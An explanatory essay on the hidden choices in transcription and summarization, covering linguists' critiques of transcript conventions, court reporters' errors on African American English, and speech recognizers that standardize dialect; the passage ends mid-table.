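# Hidden value choices in AI transcription and summarization

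## What a transcriber or summarizer has to decide

Transcription turns speech into writing, and summarization shortens a text while keeping its main content. Court reporters, secretaries, minute-takers and journalists have long done both by hand, but software now does a growing share of the work. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) transcribes recordings. Large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict text, can then shorten the transcript, tidy it or turn it into a formal record such as a doctor's note.

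A transcript or summary can't hold everything in its source, so the person or program producing it has to decide what to leave out and how to present the rest. Both tasks look mechanical, and readers of the finished document rarely learn about these decisions. Linguists have worried about them since the 1970s, at first because their own research depended on transcripts.

### What linguists found in their own transcripts

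Elinor Ochs, who studied how small children learn to talk, argued in her 1979 essay "Transcription as theory" that "transcription is a selective process reflecting theoretical goals and definitions". Davidson's *Transcription* (2009), a review of thirty years of writing on the subject, described that claim as still unrefuted. Part of Ochs's argument is that people produce words, pauses, glances and gestures all at once, more than any notation can capture. A transcriber who tried to record everything would produce an unreadable page, which is why Ochs wrote that "a more useful transcript is a more selective one", a line Davidson also quotes.

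Ochs accepted that transcribers have to select, but she was concerned that they select according to ideas about what is going on and may not notice they hold those ideas. In *The Regarded Listener*, Johnson and Erickson explain that these choices affect which aspects of speech, which movements and which participants appear central, and which fade into the background. A transcript laid out like a play usually gives lines only to whoever is talking, although listeners influence what the speaker does next by nodding or looking away. The order of columns also matters, because readers of English tend to give priority to whatever is on the left. Adults tend to treat the adult as the leading party in a conversation with a child, so Ochs suggested putting the child's words in the left-hand column to counter that tendency.

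In *The politics of transcription*, the linguist Mary Bucholtz (2000) applies the argument to transcription in police stations and newsrooms. She separates two kinds of decision. Interpretive decisions determine what goes into the transcript, which depends on what the transcriber hears and which parts of it she includes. Representational decisions determine how she writes it down, including spelling, punctuation, grammar and layout. Bucholtz admits that the two overlap in practice, but most of the problems in her main example come from interpretive decisions.

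In 1995 Bucholtz worked without pay for a public defender in California whose client had confessed on videotape to a burglary. The police transcript, typed by a transcription service, marked several passages as unintelligible. Bucholtz had only a poor third-generation copy of the recording, yet she could often make out the words, and they tended to concern the client's offer to confess in return for a kiss from his fiancée, who was also in custody. In one line of the police transcript the officer says he will not "make you deal with anybody". Bucholtz heard "make a deal with anybody", which meant the officer was bargaining with the suspect rather than shielding him. The defence submitted a revised transcript, but the court accepted the prosecution's argument that the man had confessed freely, and he went to prison for life under the state's three-strikes law.

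Bucholtz does not claim that her own version is neutral. The second listener who confirmed what she heard was the public defender, who badly wanted to agree with her. Bucholtz also kept the police wording wherever it did not harm the client, even where she had heard something else. "All transcripts take sides," she wrote, and she thought transcribers mostly do so unintentionally.

Her other extended example is a radio discussion of the 1992 Los Angeles uprising, which a newspaper later printed as a transcript. One panelist spoke African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak and that has its own rules of grammar and pronunciation. The newspaper cut 67 lines from one of his turns, presumably to save space. He had built his argument by setting topics side by side and letting listeners supply the connections, so without the middle, the remaining sentences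 no longer followed from one another. The newspaper also standardized some of his grammar but kept an "ain't" that he had rephrased as "it's not" moments later. In print, the panelist, who later won a MacArthur fellowship, came across as colourful and a little illogical.

### Naturalized and denaturalized transcripts

A transcription convention is a set of rules for turning speech into writing, such as whether to keep "um" or dialect grammar. Bucholtz places conventions on a scale between two extremes. A naturalized transcript follows the habits of written prose, with full sentences and ordinary punctuation, and the reader forgets that anyone transcribed it. A denaturalized transcript keeps the marks of speech, such as fillers, repetitions, pauses and sometimes pronunciation. The transcription trade has its own pair of terms. A clean transcript, which removes hesitations and lightly edits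 speech into readable prose, sits near the naturalized end. A verbatim transcript keeps fillers, repetitions, false starts and self-corrections, and sits closer to the other. (Some researchers use "naturalized" and "denaturalized" roughly the other way round, as Davidson notes, so the terms need care.)

Bucholtz thinks both naturalized and denaturalized transcripts can serve a political purpose. Naturalizing hides the transcriber's rewriting, and replacing a speaker's grammar with standard grammar can imply that the original was not good enough. Denaturalizing keeps the speech accurate, but readers know speech on paper mainly from novels and newspaper quotations, where editors have already cleaned it up, so a record of normal talk looks strange to them and makes the speaker seem strange too.

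Spelling makes this worse. In well-known academic books, Bucholtz found "wuz" and "enuf", spellings that record nothing unusual, since nearly everyone pronounces those words that way. One study compared a "more effective" speaker with a "less effective" one, and used the spelling "workin'" only for the second. Good intentions did not prevent distortion. A researcher who wanted to show that people with intellectual disabilities are competent in conversation respelled one man's words so heavily that readers could not decipher them. Another turned the speech of a person with a diagnosis of psychosis into near-literary prose. Since Bucholtz thinks transcription cannot be neutral, she asks transcribers to aim for responsibility instead, by saying openly and repeatedly what they chose and what was lost as a result.

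### One utterance, three transcripts

An invented example shows how much room there is. A patient at home tells a visiting nurse about a doctor's visit. Here are three ways to write down the same few seconds of sound:

- um (0.6) Doctor Okafor he come Tuesday (1.2) I tol- I tol' him no new pills
- Um, Dr. Okafor, he come Tuesday. I told, I told him no new pills.
- Dr. Okafor came Tuesday. I told him no new pills.

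The top version times the pauses in seconds and marks a clipped consonant, which a speech therapist might want. A casual reader would probably notice the spelling "tol'" and think less of the patient, although plenty of speakers drop that "d" in fast talk. The middle version keeps the filler, the restart and the verb form "come", but leaves out the pauses. The bottom version is the easiest to read and makes the patient sound brisk and certain, but it is hard to tell from it whether she was. The long pause before her refusal and the restart inside it might have come from doubt, breathlessness or nothing much, and readers of the bottom version don't know that either occurred.

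All three report the same event and none contains an invented word. They differ in the person they present.

### How a speech recognizer acquires a convention

A speech recognizer learns from recordings paired with human transcripts. During training, the network predicts the text for a stretch of sound, and software compares the prediction with the human transcript and adjusts the network to make that transcript more probable. In Whisper, a recognizer from OpenAI, one part of the network converts sound into numbers, and another part writes the text piece by piece, using those numbers and the text it has already produced. The human transcripts are the only standard of correctness in this procedure, so if the people who typed them left out "um", the correct output omits it too.

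Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026) point out in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* that transcription needs a policy on whether to keep hesitations, that most training leaves this policy implicit, and that Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of recordings whose transcripts mixed conventions. They trained versions of Whisper on blends of verbatim and clean transcripts. When between about 15% and 85% of the blend was verbatim, the models wrote down some hesitations and dropped others, and users couldn't choose between keeping and omitting them. Labelling each training example with its convention largely fixed this. When only a tenth of the examples were verbatim, the model trained without labels scored 2% on a measure of how accurately it wrote down hesitations, while the model trained with labels scored around 80%. Whisper could detect hesitations, but its ordinary training included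 no instruction about whether to write them down.

Developers score recognizers against a reference transcript, a human-made transcript that they treat as correct. The usual score is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the recognizer substituted, D the number it deleted, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words in the reference. The clean version of the patient's remark, used here as the reference, has ten words. If the recognizer returns "Dr. Oakford came Tuesday. I told him new pills," it has substituted one word (Oakford for Okafor) and deleted one ("no"), so the WER is (1 + 1 + 0) / 10, or 20%. The formula gives both errors the same weight, even though dropping the "no" cancels a refusal of treatment. It also treats the reference's convention as correct, so if the recognizer transcribed an "um" that the patient really said, the "um" would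 count as an insertion and raise the WER to 30%.

### Why a summary needs a standard of importance

A summarizer has much more room for choice than a transcriber. A text that makes ten statements allows 120 different selections of three, and every one of them could be accurate. The summarizer therefore needs a criterion besides accuracy, and the source text does not contain one. For example, a meeting might spend forty minutes on parking and one minute on a resident's objection to a demolition. A summarizer that ranks topics by time spent will keep the parking, one that ranks them by consequences will keep the objection, and one that ranks them by agreement will keep whatever most people supported and drop the objection. Sometimes a speaker says what matters most, but the summarizer still has to decide whether to adopt that ranking, since other people at the meeting may have had a different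 one.

The sociologist Martyn Hammersley (2010), writing about transcripts in *Reproducing or constructing?*, distinguishes writing down the words on a recording from describing what happened. A description answers a set of questions, stated or unstated, and different questions produce different descriptions that can all be true. A summary is a description in this sense, even when every phrase in it comes from the source.

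An LLM has no separate step for settling these questions. It learns from text to predict the next word or part of a word, and developers then usually train it further on sample answers and on people's judgments of which answers are better. To produce a summary, the software gives the model an instruction and the source text, and the model generates a continuation piece by piece. This procedure doesn't require a list of facts ranked by importance, so any ranking is implicit in the trained network and comes from the summaries in the training data, the preferences of the people who judged the answers, and the wording of the instruction.

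*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to infer that ordering from the summaries models produce. It assumes that the least important information should be dropped first as the permitted length shrinks, so it compares summaries of different lengths to see what a model keeps longest. The models ranked information hierarchically across lengths, which is evidence that they apply a standard of importance. This consistency doesn't show whether the standard is a good one for the people who appear in the text or for those who rely on the summary.

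### Silent choices

A silent choice is a decision between defensible alternatives that affects how someone is represented and that the output does not disclose. The decision need not be deliberate. Bucholtz doubted that the police transcriber had set out to flatter the officer, and a speech recognizer does not deliberate when it drops an "um". Each still counts as a decision because a competent person could have defended a different output.

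Plain errors fall outside the definition because they have no defensible alternative. Hammersley helps draw this boundary because he resists the idea that transcripts are entirely constructed. He lists nine sorts of decision that transcribers face, from timing silences to labelling speakers as "teacher" and "student", but he holds that, pronunciation aside, there is only one true way to write down the words in a stretch of talk. A transcriber can mishear, unlike a novelist inventing dialogue, because there was real speech to hear. On that view, the officer in California either said "a deal" or did not, and one of the two transcripts contains an error. But when a poor recording leaves two reasonable hearings, printing one of them with no mark of doubt is a silent choice, even though only one can be right.

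Statistical bias is a pattern across many outputs, such as a recognizer making more errors for one group of speakers than for another, so it can't be seen in a single transcript. A reader can find a silent choice by comparing one transcript with its recording. In the interrogation transcript, the typist wrote "you got to understand" when they thought the suspect was speaking, and "you've got to understand" when the officer used the same construction. Either spelling is defensible, but using one for the suspect and the other for the officer is harder to defend. If many transcripts did this, the silent choices would add up to a statistical bias.

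A transcriber can also make the same change openly. *The indispensable intermediaries*, a Norwegian study of people who care for relatives after a hospital stay, reports that its interviews were written out in standard Norwegian instead of dialect. It adds that standardizing can make a speaker's meaning clearer while removing some of the person's distinctiveness and emotion. Because the paper discloses the change, readers can take it into account.

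In *Variation in transcription*, Bucholtz (2007) describes making the same kind of decision without disclosing it. As a graduate student, she published a teenager's statement about being a nerd as one confident paragraph. When she went back to the recording years later, she found that the statement was full of hesitation and that her own questions ("So that makes you nerds?") had prompted and interrupted it. She had cut all of this, and she presented the tidy version at a conference only a few weeks after giving a paper on the politics of transcription at another. She is fairly mild about the simplifying, which she thinks can serve a reader well, but she harshly criticizes her failure to mark the cuts with ellipses.

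The patient's remark contains material for four tests of the definition.

Mishearing the name "Okafor" and writing "Oakford" is a plain error that no transcription convention permits. In *Transcribing speech shapes power and bias*, Rodriguez Louro (2026) gives a real example from typing. She entered "Boorloo", the Nyungar name for Perth, and autocorrect changed it to "Barolo", the wine. Each such change is an error, and if Aboriginal names are changed more often than English ones, there is also a bias. The closest thing to a choice came earlier, when developers decided which words the system would learn.

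A transcriber can reasonably keep or delete a patient's "um", so what matters is whether deleting it affects how she appears. It might in a record of whether she agreed to treatment, because the filler is one of the few traces of how firmly she spoke, but it would not in a dictated shopping list. Deleting it from the treatment record is a silent choice unless the document says that the transcriber removed fillers.

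Changing the patient's "come" to "came" is a clearer case. Some transcribers would keep her grammar out of respect for how she talks, and others would standardize it to protect her from readers' prejudice. Both have a point, and either way the reader forms a picture of her without knowing that someone made the decision. A speech recognizer might print "came" because it misheard the vowel or because its training transcripts standardized such verbs, and the output would look the same.

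*The omitted objection.* Suppose the summary reads "Dr. Okafor visited on Tuesday to discuss new medication," leaving out the refusal. That is a reasonable summary for a log of home visits, but it is wrong for a medication record, since the refusal is the one thing the next nurse has to know. For uses between these two, people could honestly disagree about whether the refusal belongs, and omitting it means making that choice without telling the reader. This case is the hardest of the four to classify because the answer depends on the summary's purpose, which the summary may not mention. Heading the page "Summary" does not settle the matter, because readers will know that something is missing but not that it is a refusal.

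### Is a convention that fits its purpose neutral enough?

A practical reader may be unconcerned by much of this, with good reason. Every record leaves things out. Courts, clinics and phonetics laboratories want different things left out, and the people who use their records generally know the rules. On this view, a convention is neutral enough if it suits its purpose, and the fact that all records omit something is no reason to object to a particular one.

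Some linguists support this view. Du Bois (1991) wrote that a transcription's purpose necessarily shapes it. Jane Edwards held that a transcript suited to the researcher's goals spares the reader irrelevant detail, while a badly chosen one misleads. Ko and Burch (2025), in *Transcription as an iterative and interpretive practice*, apply the idea to recordings in Apsáalooke, or Crow, a language of Montana. They prepare a naturalized version for learners and a denaturalized one for advanced students and researchers, and they explain that both leave out laughter, intonation and the interviewer. Hammersley would add that the words existed before anyone transcribed them, and that talk of "constructing" them can lead people to treat records as fiction.

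One difficulty is deciding whose purpose the record should serve. The interrogation transcript served the police department's purpose well enough. Another is that a record may later be used for a purpose its maker didn't foresee. Bucholtz describes how Du Bois, in a 2003 paper on grammar, removed the brackets marking overlapping speech from some of his examples, which was a sensible simplification for that paper. He later noticed that people seem to talk over one another especially often when they are evaluating something, a pattern readers couldn't see in the simplified examples. Du Bois had disclosed the omission in a footnote, and the full recordings were available. Few care plans or police files come with both a note of what was left out and a full recording.

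The disagreement is partly empirical. Researchers could test it directly by preparing records of the same recordings under two conventions, giving each set to a different group of readers, and asking the question the record is meant to help answer, such as whether a witness is believable or whether a patient consented. It would strongly support the practical view if the two groups gave matching answers for speakers of different backgrounds, and count against it if their answers differed, even for only some speakers. Evidence that records regularly reach readers who don't know the convention would also count against it.

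The limited evidence leans against the practical view but doesn't settle it. Alexandra Jaffe and Shana Walton, whose work Bucholtz cites, found that readers judge speakers by nonstandard spelling, usually negatively, even when the spelling marks no unusual pronunciation and the readers know they are looking at a transcript. That finding bears directly on representational choices. Rodriguez Louro reports a study from Cornell and Carnegie Mellon in which viewers of a video with faulty automatic subtitles rated the speaker as less clear and less knowledgeable than viewers with accurate subtitles did. Because those faults were errors, the study is weak evidence about conventions, but it suggests that readers blame the speaker for what the transcriber did.

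The practical view also assumes that someone fitted the transcription conventions to their use. The Apsáalooke transcripts were made by two linguists who knew their readers. A general-purpose recognizer that has learned a mixture of conventions made for other purposes may keep a hesitation in one sentence and drop it in the next, as Wagner and colleagues found. Nobody can defend its output as suited to a clinic or a courtroom until someone has chosen a convention for that setting and made the software follow it.

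## Court reporters writing down African American English

American courts long ago chose the convention of verbatim transcription, which federal law requires of the court reporters who record trials and hearings. The organizations that certify these reporters demand 95% or 98% accuracy. The record matters most on appeal, because appeal judges were not at the trial and tend to treat anything missing from the transcript as if it never happened. In 2019 two linguists, a sociologist and a lawyer published an experiment testing whether court reporters are that accurate when they transcribe people who speak African American English.

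### Twenty-seven reporters and 83 sentences

*Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019) tested 27 certified court reporters in Philadelphia, a third of the city's official pool. Nine native speakers of AAE, from Philadelphia, Harlem and Jersey City, read 83 sentences aloud. The sentences came from real speech, and the researchers picked them to cover 13 grammatical features of the dialect.

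Each reporter heard a warning tone, the same sentence twice, and then ten seconds of silence. The reporters had to transcribe the sentence as they would in court and paraphrase it in "classroom English". In *Testifying While Black*, their summary for general readers, Jones and Kalbfeld add that the reporters found the sound better than in court and the voices typical of those they heard there. Many finished typing with about five seconds to spare.

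On average, the reporters got 82.9% of words and 59.5% of whole sentences right. Accurso reports in *Court Reporters Likely Fail to Accurately Transcribe Testimony* that individual word scores ranged from 58.4% to 91.2%, so even the best reporter fell short of the lower certification standard. Word accuracy is a fairer measure than sentence accuracy, because a reporter who gets 95% of words right, with mistakes scattered at random, will still make a mistake in about a quarter of six-word sentences. The reporters got about 17 in every hundred words wrong, while certification allows at most five.

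Twenty-seven reporters each transcribed 83 sentences, producing 2,241 transcriptions. Accurso quotes the paper's count that 701 of these, or 31%, changed who did something, what they did, when or where they did it, or how forcefully the speaker put it. About 40% of the transcriptions contained a mistake, so roughly three in four of the faulty ones changed the content. Some of the rest were nonsense that a reader would notice, as when one reporter typed "Wallets is the friend big" for "Mark sister friend been got married".

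### Habitual "be" and stressed "been"

The more dangerous mistakes produced sensible English, and two of them show how the grammar caused the trouble.

AAE uses "am", "is" and "are" as standard English does, but speakers can leave out "is" and "are". "He in that neighborhood" means he is there now. AAE also has a "be" that never changes form and marks a habit. "He be in that neighborhood" means he is usually there, and "He don't be in that neighborhood" means he usually isn't, which leaves open whether he was there on any particular night.

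One reporter heard it and typed "We going to be in this neighborhood". That changes the person, drops the "not" and turns a habit into a plan. *More Than What Meets the Ear* (Alger, 2021), a law student's article that draws on the experiment, gives another reporter's version of a nearly identical sentence: "He don't want to be in this neighborhood". The added "want to" implies that the man is in the neighborhood and unhappy about it. A listener who takes habitual "be" for a botched "is" has to make the word fit the sentence some other way, and inserting "want to" or "going to" before it does that.

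The other sentence was "That cop partner been got transferred". Speakers of AAE can leave off the possessive "'s", and when they stress "been" heavily, it places an event well in the past. The sentence therefore means that the cop's partner got transferred a long time ago. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Are Philly court reporters accurate with black dialect?* (2019) recounts that a reporter typed "That cop partner, Ben, got transferred". This version turns "been" into the partner's name and omits that the transfer happened long ago. Another reporter also wrote "been" as "Ben" in a different sentence.

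Even a transcript with the right words, such as "been got transferred", doesn't show the stress on "been". Alger notes that court reporters frown on using underlining or capitals because they regard them as interpretation. Without the stress, a reader who doesn't know the construction may think "She been married" means that the marriage is over, when it means that she married long ago and is still married.

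"Ben" is a plain error, since no convention permits it. Other changes in the experiment are closer to silent choices. Some reporters disliked writing the n-word and replaced it with something milder, a choice defensible on grounds of decency. But in AAE, a phrase containing that word can refer to the speaker. A sentence meaning "I got home a long time ago" became "He got home", with no sign that anyone had replaced a word.

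### Typing the words and knowing what they mean

The reporters did much worse at paraphrasing than at transcribing. On average, they paraphrased 33% of the sentences correctly. (Jones and Kalbfeld also give a failure rate of 77%, which is inconsistent with this figure.) The two skills were only loosely connected. A few reporters understood a sentence but typed it wrongly, and some typed every word correctly but paraphrased the sentence wrongly. A stenographer's machine records sounds in a phonetic code, so a practised typist can take down sounds without following the meaning.

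Black reporters, about seven of the 27, did not transcribe significantly more accurately than the others, but they did paraphrase better. Accurso quotes the paper's conclusion that neither group seemed to understand most of what it heard, but that the other reporters were significantly worse at conveying the meaning. Jones and Kalbfeld suspect that neighborhood and attitude explain why shared race didn't help more with the transcripts. Black reporters often made a point of saying that they didn't "speak like that". The researchers also tested seven lawyers, and the Black lawyers did far better than the rest. With groups this small, one or two unusual people could shift the averages. One white reporter, for example, got stressed "been" right every time.

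### The reporters' objection

Two professional associations answered the press coverage in a letter, published in The JCR's *NCRA and PCRA respond to article on accuracy of transcription* (2019). They objected that the experiment was not live testimony, so the volunteers could not interrupt, call for an interpreter or check the live display of the transcript, as reporters can in court. They also pointed out that court reporters don't paraphrase, so a test of paraphrasing measures something outside their job.

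The associations are right that paraphrasing doesn't measure the accuracy of the record, and Jones and Kalbfeld concede that it isn't part of the reporters' job. Understanding still matters to the associations' other argument, because reporters interrupt when they notice that something has gone wrong. "Wallets is the friend big" would probably prompt a question, but a reporter who heard "That cop partner, Ben, got transferred" would have no reason to doubt the name and wouldn't ask. Many of the volunteers also said they felt discouraged from asking for clarification, although Philadelphia's court protocols instruct them to.

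Testing reporters on isolated sentences is a more serious limit. In a real hearing, the lawyer's question and the witness's earlier answers would often have ruled out a wrong reading. The test sentences were also dense with AAE grammar, while testimony includes many dates, addresses and simple yeses, so 82.9% probably underestimates accuracy on a whole transcript. Other conditions made the task easier. The sound was good, the reporters heard every sentence twice, and by Alger's account they had unlimited time afterwards to correct their work, though many declined to use it.

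All the reporters came from Philadelphia, but some of the recorded speakers were from Harlem or Jersey City, so unfamiliar accents may account for part of the error. Jones and Kalbfeld also describe no matching set of standard English sentences. They compare the results with the certification standard, which reporters meet under different conditions. Walker (2026), in *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English*, partly fills that gap with an experiment on the private transcription services that American courts and lawyers use. Both human transcribers and AI made more mistakes on Black English than on standard American English, often in ways that mattered legally. This makes it less likely that the Philadelphia result came only from an artificial test, although Walker's experiment did not test court reporters working in a courtroom.

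The obvious next study would compare official transcripts with courtroom recordings. Without a recording, a plausible error can go uncorrected indefinitely. Alger describes a New York grand jury transcript in which a witness confessed that he "shot the dude". Someone had accidentally recorded the session, and in the revised transcript the witness said he "shut the door".

### What the certificate measures

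Individual reporters mishear testimony, but they don't decide what they are tested on. VICE's *Court Reporters May Be Writing Down Black People’s Testimonies Wrong* says the certification test covers speed, punctuation, spelling, and legal and medical terms, all in standard American English. The test relies mainly on the speech of lawyers and judges. None of the 27 reporters had any training in AAE, in a city where 44% of residents are Black.

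That decision fits the definition of a silent choice. The certifying bodies could reasonably have included other dialects, leaving them out affects how witnesses appear on paper, and readers cannot tell from a transcript that the reporter earned the 95% on a different kind of speech. The existing test can be defended, since it has to be the same for everybody and no exam could cover every variety of English a reporter might meet. This defence is weaker for a dialect that reporters in Philadelphia hear all the time, and several of the volunteers remarked that the recorded voices sounded like criminal court.

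Jones and colleagues want certification to cover the dialects reporters are most likely to encounter, but they oppose courtroom interpreters for AAE. Alger adds that some speakers would find an interpreter demeaning, and that the record would contain the interpreter's words instead of the witness's. The reporters were keen to improve, but some wished the speakers used "better" English, and some assumed from the voices alone that the speakers were criminals. Jones and Kalbfeld treat this as a common prejudice among professionals whose training didn't match their work, and don't accuse the reporters of intending harm.

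Alger, drawing on earlier research into court reporting, writes that readers of transcripts expect reporters to tidy speech that seems ungrammatical. Better tests would not remove that expectation, though in their letter the associations insist that reporters never put their own judgment of what a speaker should have said above the actual words. In the experiment, "I was wondering when you tryna go" became "when you try and go". A reporter in the habit of tidying would see only a spelling correction, but the speaker was asking when somebody intended to go, and the tidied version is about an attempt.

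Judges also need some knowledge of AAE, because they can misunderstand even a correct transcript. In Black communities, "a minute" can mean several hours, but the correct transcript is still "a minute". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the word "minute" was one topic at a closed workshop on AAE, which dozens of judges attended after the study.

### "Finna" in the Sixth Circuit

How the judges themselves heard a 911 call was at issue in the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Arnold* (2007). Joseph Arnold was appealing his federal conviction for possessing a gun as a felon. In 2002 his girlfriend's daughter, Tamica Gordon, had called 911 and reported that he had pulled a pistol on her. She didn't appear at the trial, so the prosecution played the recording. The rules of evidence allowed this only if she had spoken before she had time to invent a story, and the tense of one clause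 had some bearing on whether she had.

In *United States v. Joseph Arnold*, the trial judge listened to the recording five times and heard "he's fixing to shoot me", in the present tense. Judge Moore, dissenting from the appeal decision, heard "I guess he finna shoot me". She cited Urban Dictionary, a website of user-written slang definitions, which defines "finna" as a contraction of "fixing to". Because the clause had neither "is" nor "was", she called its tense "sheer guesswork".

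AAE speakers can drop "is" but not "was", so "he finna shoot me" can only mean that he is about to shoot. If Moore heard the words correctly, her transcript was more faithful than the trial judge's standardized version, but she misread it, while his version kept the tense. Transcribing a speaker's dialect preserves the meaning only for readers who know its grammar.

Jones and Kalbfeld overstate how much the appeal depended on a judge's view of "finna". That judge, Moore, was in the minority. The majority held that the word would make no difference, because a shooting in the near future was what Gordon feared, and Arnold had not contested the trial judge's reading of the tape. Police had also found a gun matching her description under his car seat. Moore's misreading would have helped Arnold, the defendant, because the AAE speaker in this case was Gordon, his accuser.

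In a Louisiana case, a judge's reading of the dialect mattered more directly. In 2017 the state's supreme court declined to hear an appeal by a suspect who had asked police, "why don't you just give me a lawyer dog". "Dog" here is a form of address, like "man". One justice wrote that the reference to a "lawyer dog" was too ambiguous to count as a request for counsel. Alger thinks a missing comma may have contributed.

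### Rachel Jeantel's testimony

The Philadelphia researchers got their idea from the 2013 trial of George Zimmerman, a neighborhood watchman who had shot and killed Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager, in Florida. Rachel Jeantel, aged 19, had been on the phone with Martin until shortly before he died. She testified for almost six hours, but the jury left her evidence out of its deliberations. King and Rickford argue in *Language on Trial* (2023) that her dialect counted against her. One juror said she didn't find Jeantel credible and had never heard some of the phrases Jeantel used. King and Rickford accept that the acquittal may have had other causes, including the choice of a murder charge and the make-up of the jury.

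The jurors heard Jeantel in person and could consult a transcript only by asking for a passage to be played back, so errors in the typed record can't explain much of their reaction. At least once, the reporter's power to interrupt worked as the associations say it should. Jeantel said "second later", without the plural "s" or a number, and when the court reporter asked her to clarify, she answered, "A couple second later".

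The transcript of an earlier interview did more harm. Before the trial, the prosecutor had asked Jeantel whether she could tell who was shouting "Get off!" over the phone. In the transcript, she answers "I couldn't know Trayvon" and then "I couldn't hear Trayvon", neither of which makes much sense as a reply. A linguist who listened to a broadcast of the recording thought she had probably said "I could an' it was Trayvon", with the "d" of "and" dropped, as the sound rules of AAE allow. If so, she had identified Martin as the one shouting. Jones, King and Rickford also concluded that the transcript was wrong. The typed answer contradicted her trial testimony, and the defence used it to attack her credibility.

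## Speech recognizers and language models that standardize African American English

Some commercial transcription companies train speech recognizers on transcripts that they pay people to type. If those typists tend to write standard English when they hear African American English, the recognizer can learn to do the same for every customer, whereas a court reporter who tidies a witness's grammar affects only the hearings that reporter records.

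### Ten hours of speech, six transcripts

Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024), in *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, gathered six transcripts of the same ten hours of AAE to find out how and why they differed. Five of the seven authors worked for Rev, an American transcription company. The recordings came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public collection of interviews with AAE speakers. People typed four of the transcripts and software produced two:

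- CORAAL's own transcript, which linguists familiar with AAE typed and corrected in several passes
- a verbatim transcript from Rev
- another from Rev, ordered with the accent tag "Other African American" in the hope of reaching transcribers who knew the dialect
- a verbatim transcript from Amberscript, a competing company
- the output of Rev's own recognizer
- the output of Whisper

The researchers scored four transcripts made by professionals against one another, treating one as the reference and another as if a machine had produced it. The word error rates ranged from about 10% to about 20%. The recognizers' scores also changed by up to five percentage points depending on which human transcript served as the reference, with no change to the software.

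The researchers then wrote automatic tests for three possible explanations of the differences. Some transcripts might be more verbatim than others, some might replace AAE grammar with standard grammar (which 17 of the tests checked), and some might spell reduced forms differently, such as "gonna" or "going to". Verbatim style accounted for the largest share of the differences, followed by dialect grammar, while reduced forms explained very few. The researchers rank grammar highest for how badly it can misrepresent a speaker and verbatim style lowest, because everybody hesitates and leaving out an "um" doesn't change the content.

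The tests compared transcripts only with each other, so they could detect where one had an AAE form and another had the standard one, but not which form the speaker had used. The authors assume that CORAAL's version is usually closest to the recording because of who made it.

The evidence that Rev's recognizer learned its habits from Rev's transcribers is mixed. Overall, Rev's human and machine transcripts resembled each other more than they resembled the rest, and the recognizer and Rev's untagged transcript differed least in verbatim style, as one would expect of software trained on work done under the same rules. But grammar made up an unusually high share of the differences between the recognizer and the untagged transcript, about as high as between the recognizer and CORAAL. The recognizer may standardize at a different rate from the people it learned from. The high share may also result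 from the way it is calculated, as a share of all the differences between two transcripts. When two transcripts agree about fillers, grammar makes up more of the differences that remain. The researchers suspect that Rev's transcribers and its recognizer both lean towards standard English, and suggest that Rev's style guide may be one reason.

### Style guides on dialect

Two transcribers could both follow the guide's instruction to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken" and still transcribe the same AAE sentence differently. Suppose a speaker says "they was at my mama house". A transcriber who learned at school that this is bad grammar will type "they were at my mama's house". A transcriber who knows that "was" with a plural subject and a possessive without "'s" both follow the rules of AAE will leave the sentence as spoken.

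Training on the standardized version pushes the recognizer towards printing "were" for the sound of "was". This change can then improve the recognizer's score. Against the standardized reference, a recognizer that prints the speaker's actual six words makes two substitutions, for a WER of 2/6, or 33%, while one that prints the standard version scores 0%. If the faithful transcript is the reference, the two scores swap.

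Rev's *Style Guide References*, a page for customers, has a similar tension between promising speech "in the speaker's own words" and promising "American English grammar and punctuation". The default service may write "gonna" as "going to", and a transcriber may correct a pronunciation that hinders understanding, such as "warshar" for "washer". Customers can pay extra for a verbatim transcript, but the page lists no separate option for dialect grammar. Heuser and colleagues suggested that Rev consider adding one.

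The *Main Style Guide* of CastingWords, another transcription company, is clearer. It requires standard US spelling and punctuation, but it also tells transcribers, "Do not correct the speaker's grammar". It warns them that words that make no sense in context are probably a mishearing. This helps a transcriber who has typed "hot gowns" when an airport security officer said "pat-downs". But a transcriber who doesn't know the construction in "been got transferred" might wrongly conclude that they had misheard it. A Philadelphia court reporter mistook the "been" in that phrase for the name of a man, Ben.

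Under Filevine's *Slang, Speaker Dialect, and Abbreviations*, people who transcribe depositions (sworn testimony taken before a trial) must type "workin'" as "working". The reviewer decides how much slang to keep and has to balance completeness against readability.

Whisper's training transcripts followed many conventions rather than a single style guide, but the model can produce similar results. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025) includes a manual check of 200 utterances on which Whisper and human transcribers disagreed. In some, Whisper wrote "going to" and "kind of" where the humans wrote "gonna" and "kinda". The check did not focus on AAE, so it shows only that Whisper sometimes standardizes casual speech.

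Researchers who study dialect bias also have to choose a convention for their reference transcripts. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (2024) changed every reduced form in its AAE references to the full form because the training transcripts contained no reduced forms. Otherwise, each "gonna" would have counted as an error, even though the software had no chance to learn that spelling. The paper discloses the change, but the resulting score doesn't measure whether the software standardizes such forms.

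*A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (Blaschke, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) provides transcriptions of southeast German dialects in both dialect and Standard German. The best recognizer sometimes standardized the grammar but often stayed closer to the dialect, so users would have trouble predicting which they would get.

### Error rates for Black speakers since 2020

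*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020) is the best-known study of recognizers' errors on Black Americans' speech. Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of speech from five US cities, matching Black and white speakers by age and gender. All five systems did worse on the Black speakers. The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, so the researchers attributed it to how the systems processed sound rather than to differences in vocabulary or grammar.

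Two later papers report error rates by race. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested four of the same companies' systems on word lists. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recognizers that anyone can download on sentences read aloud by American speakers. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group on all nine recognizers, two of which appear in the table.

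| Source | Systems | Speech | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers |
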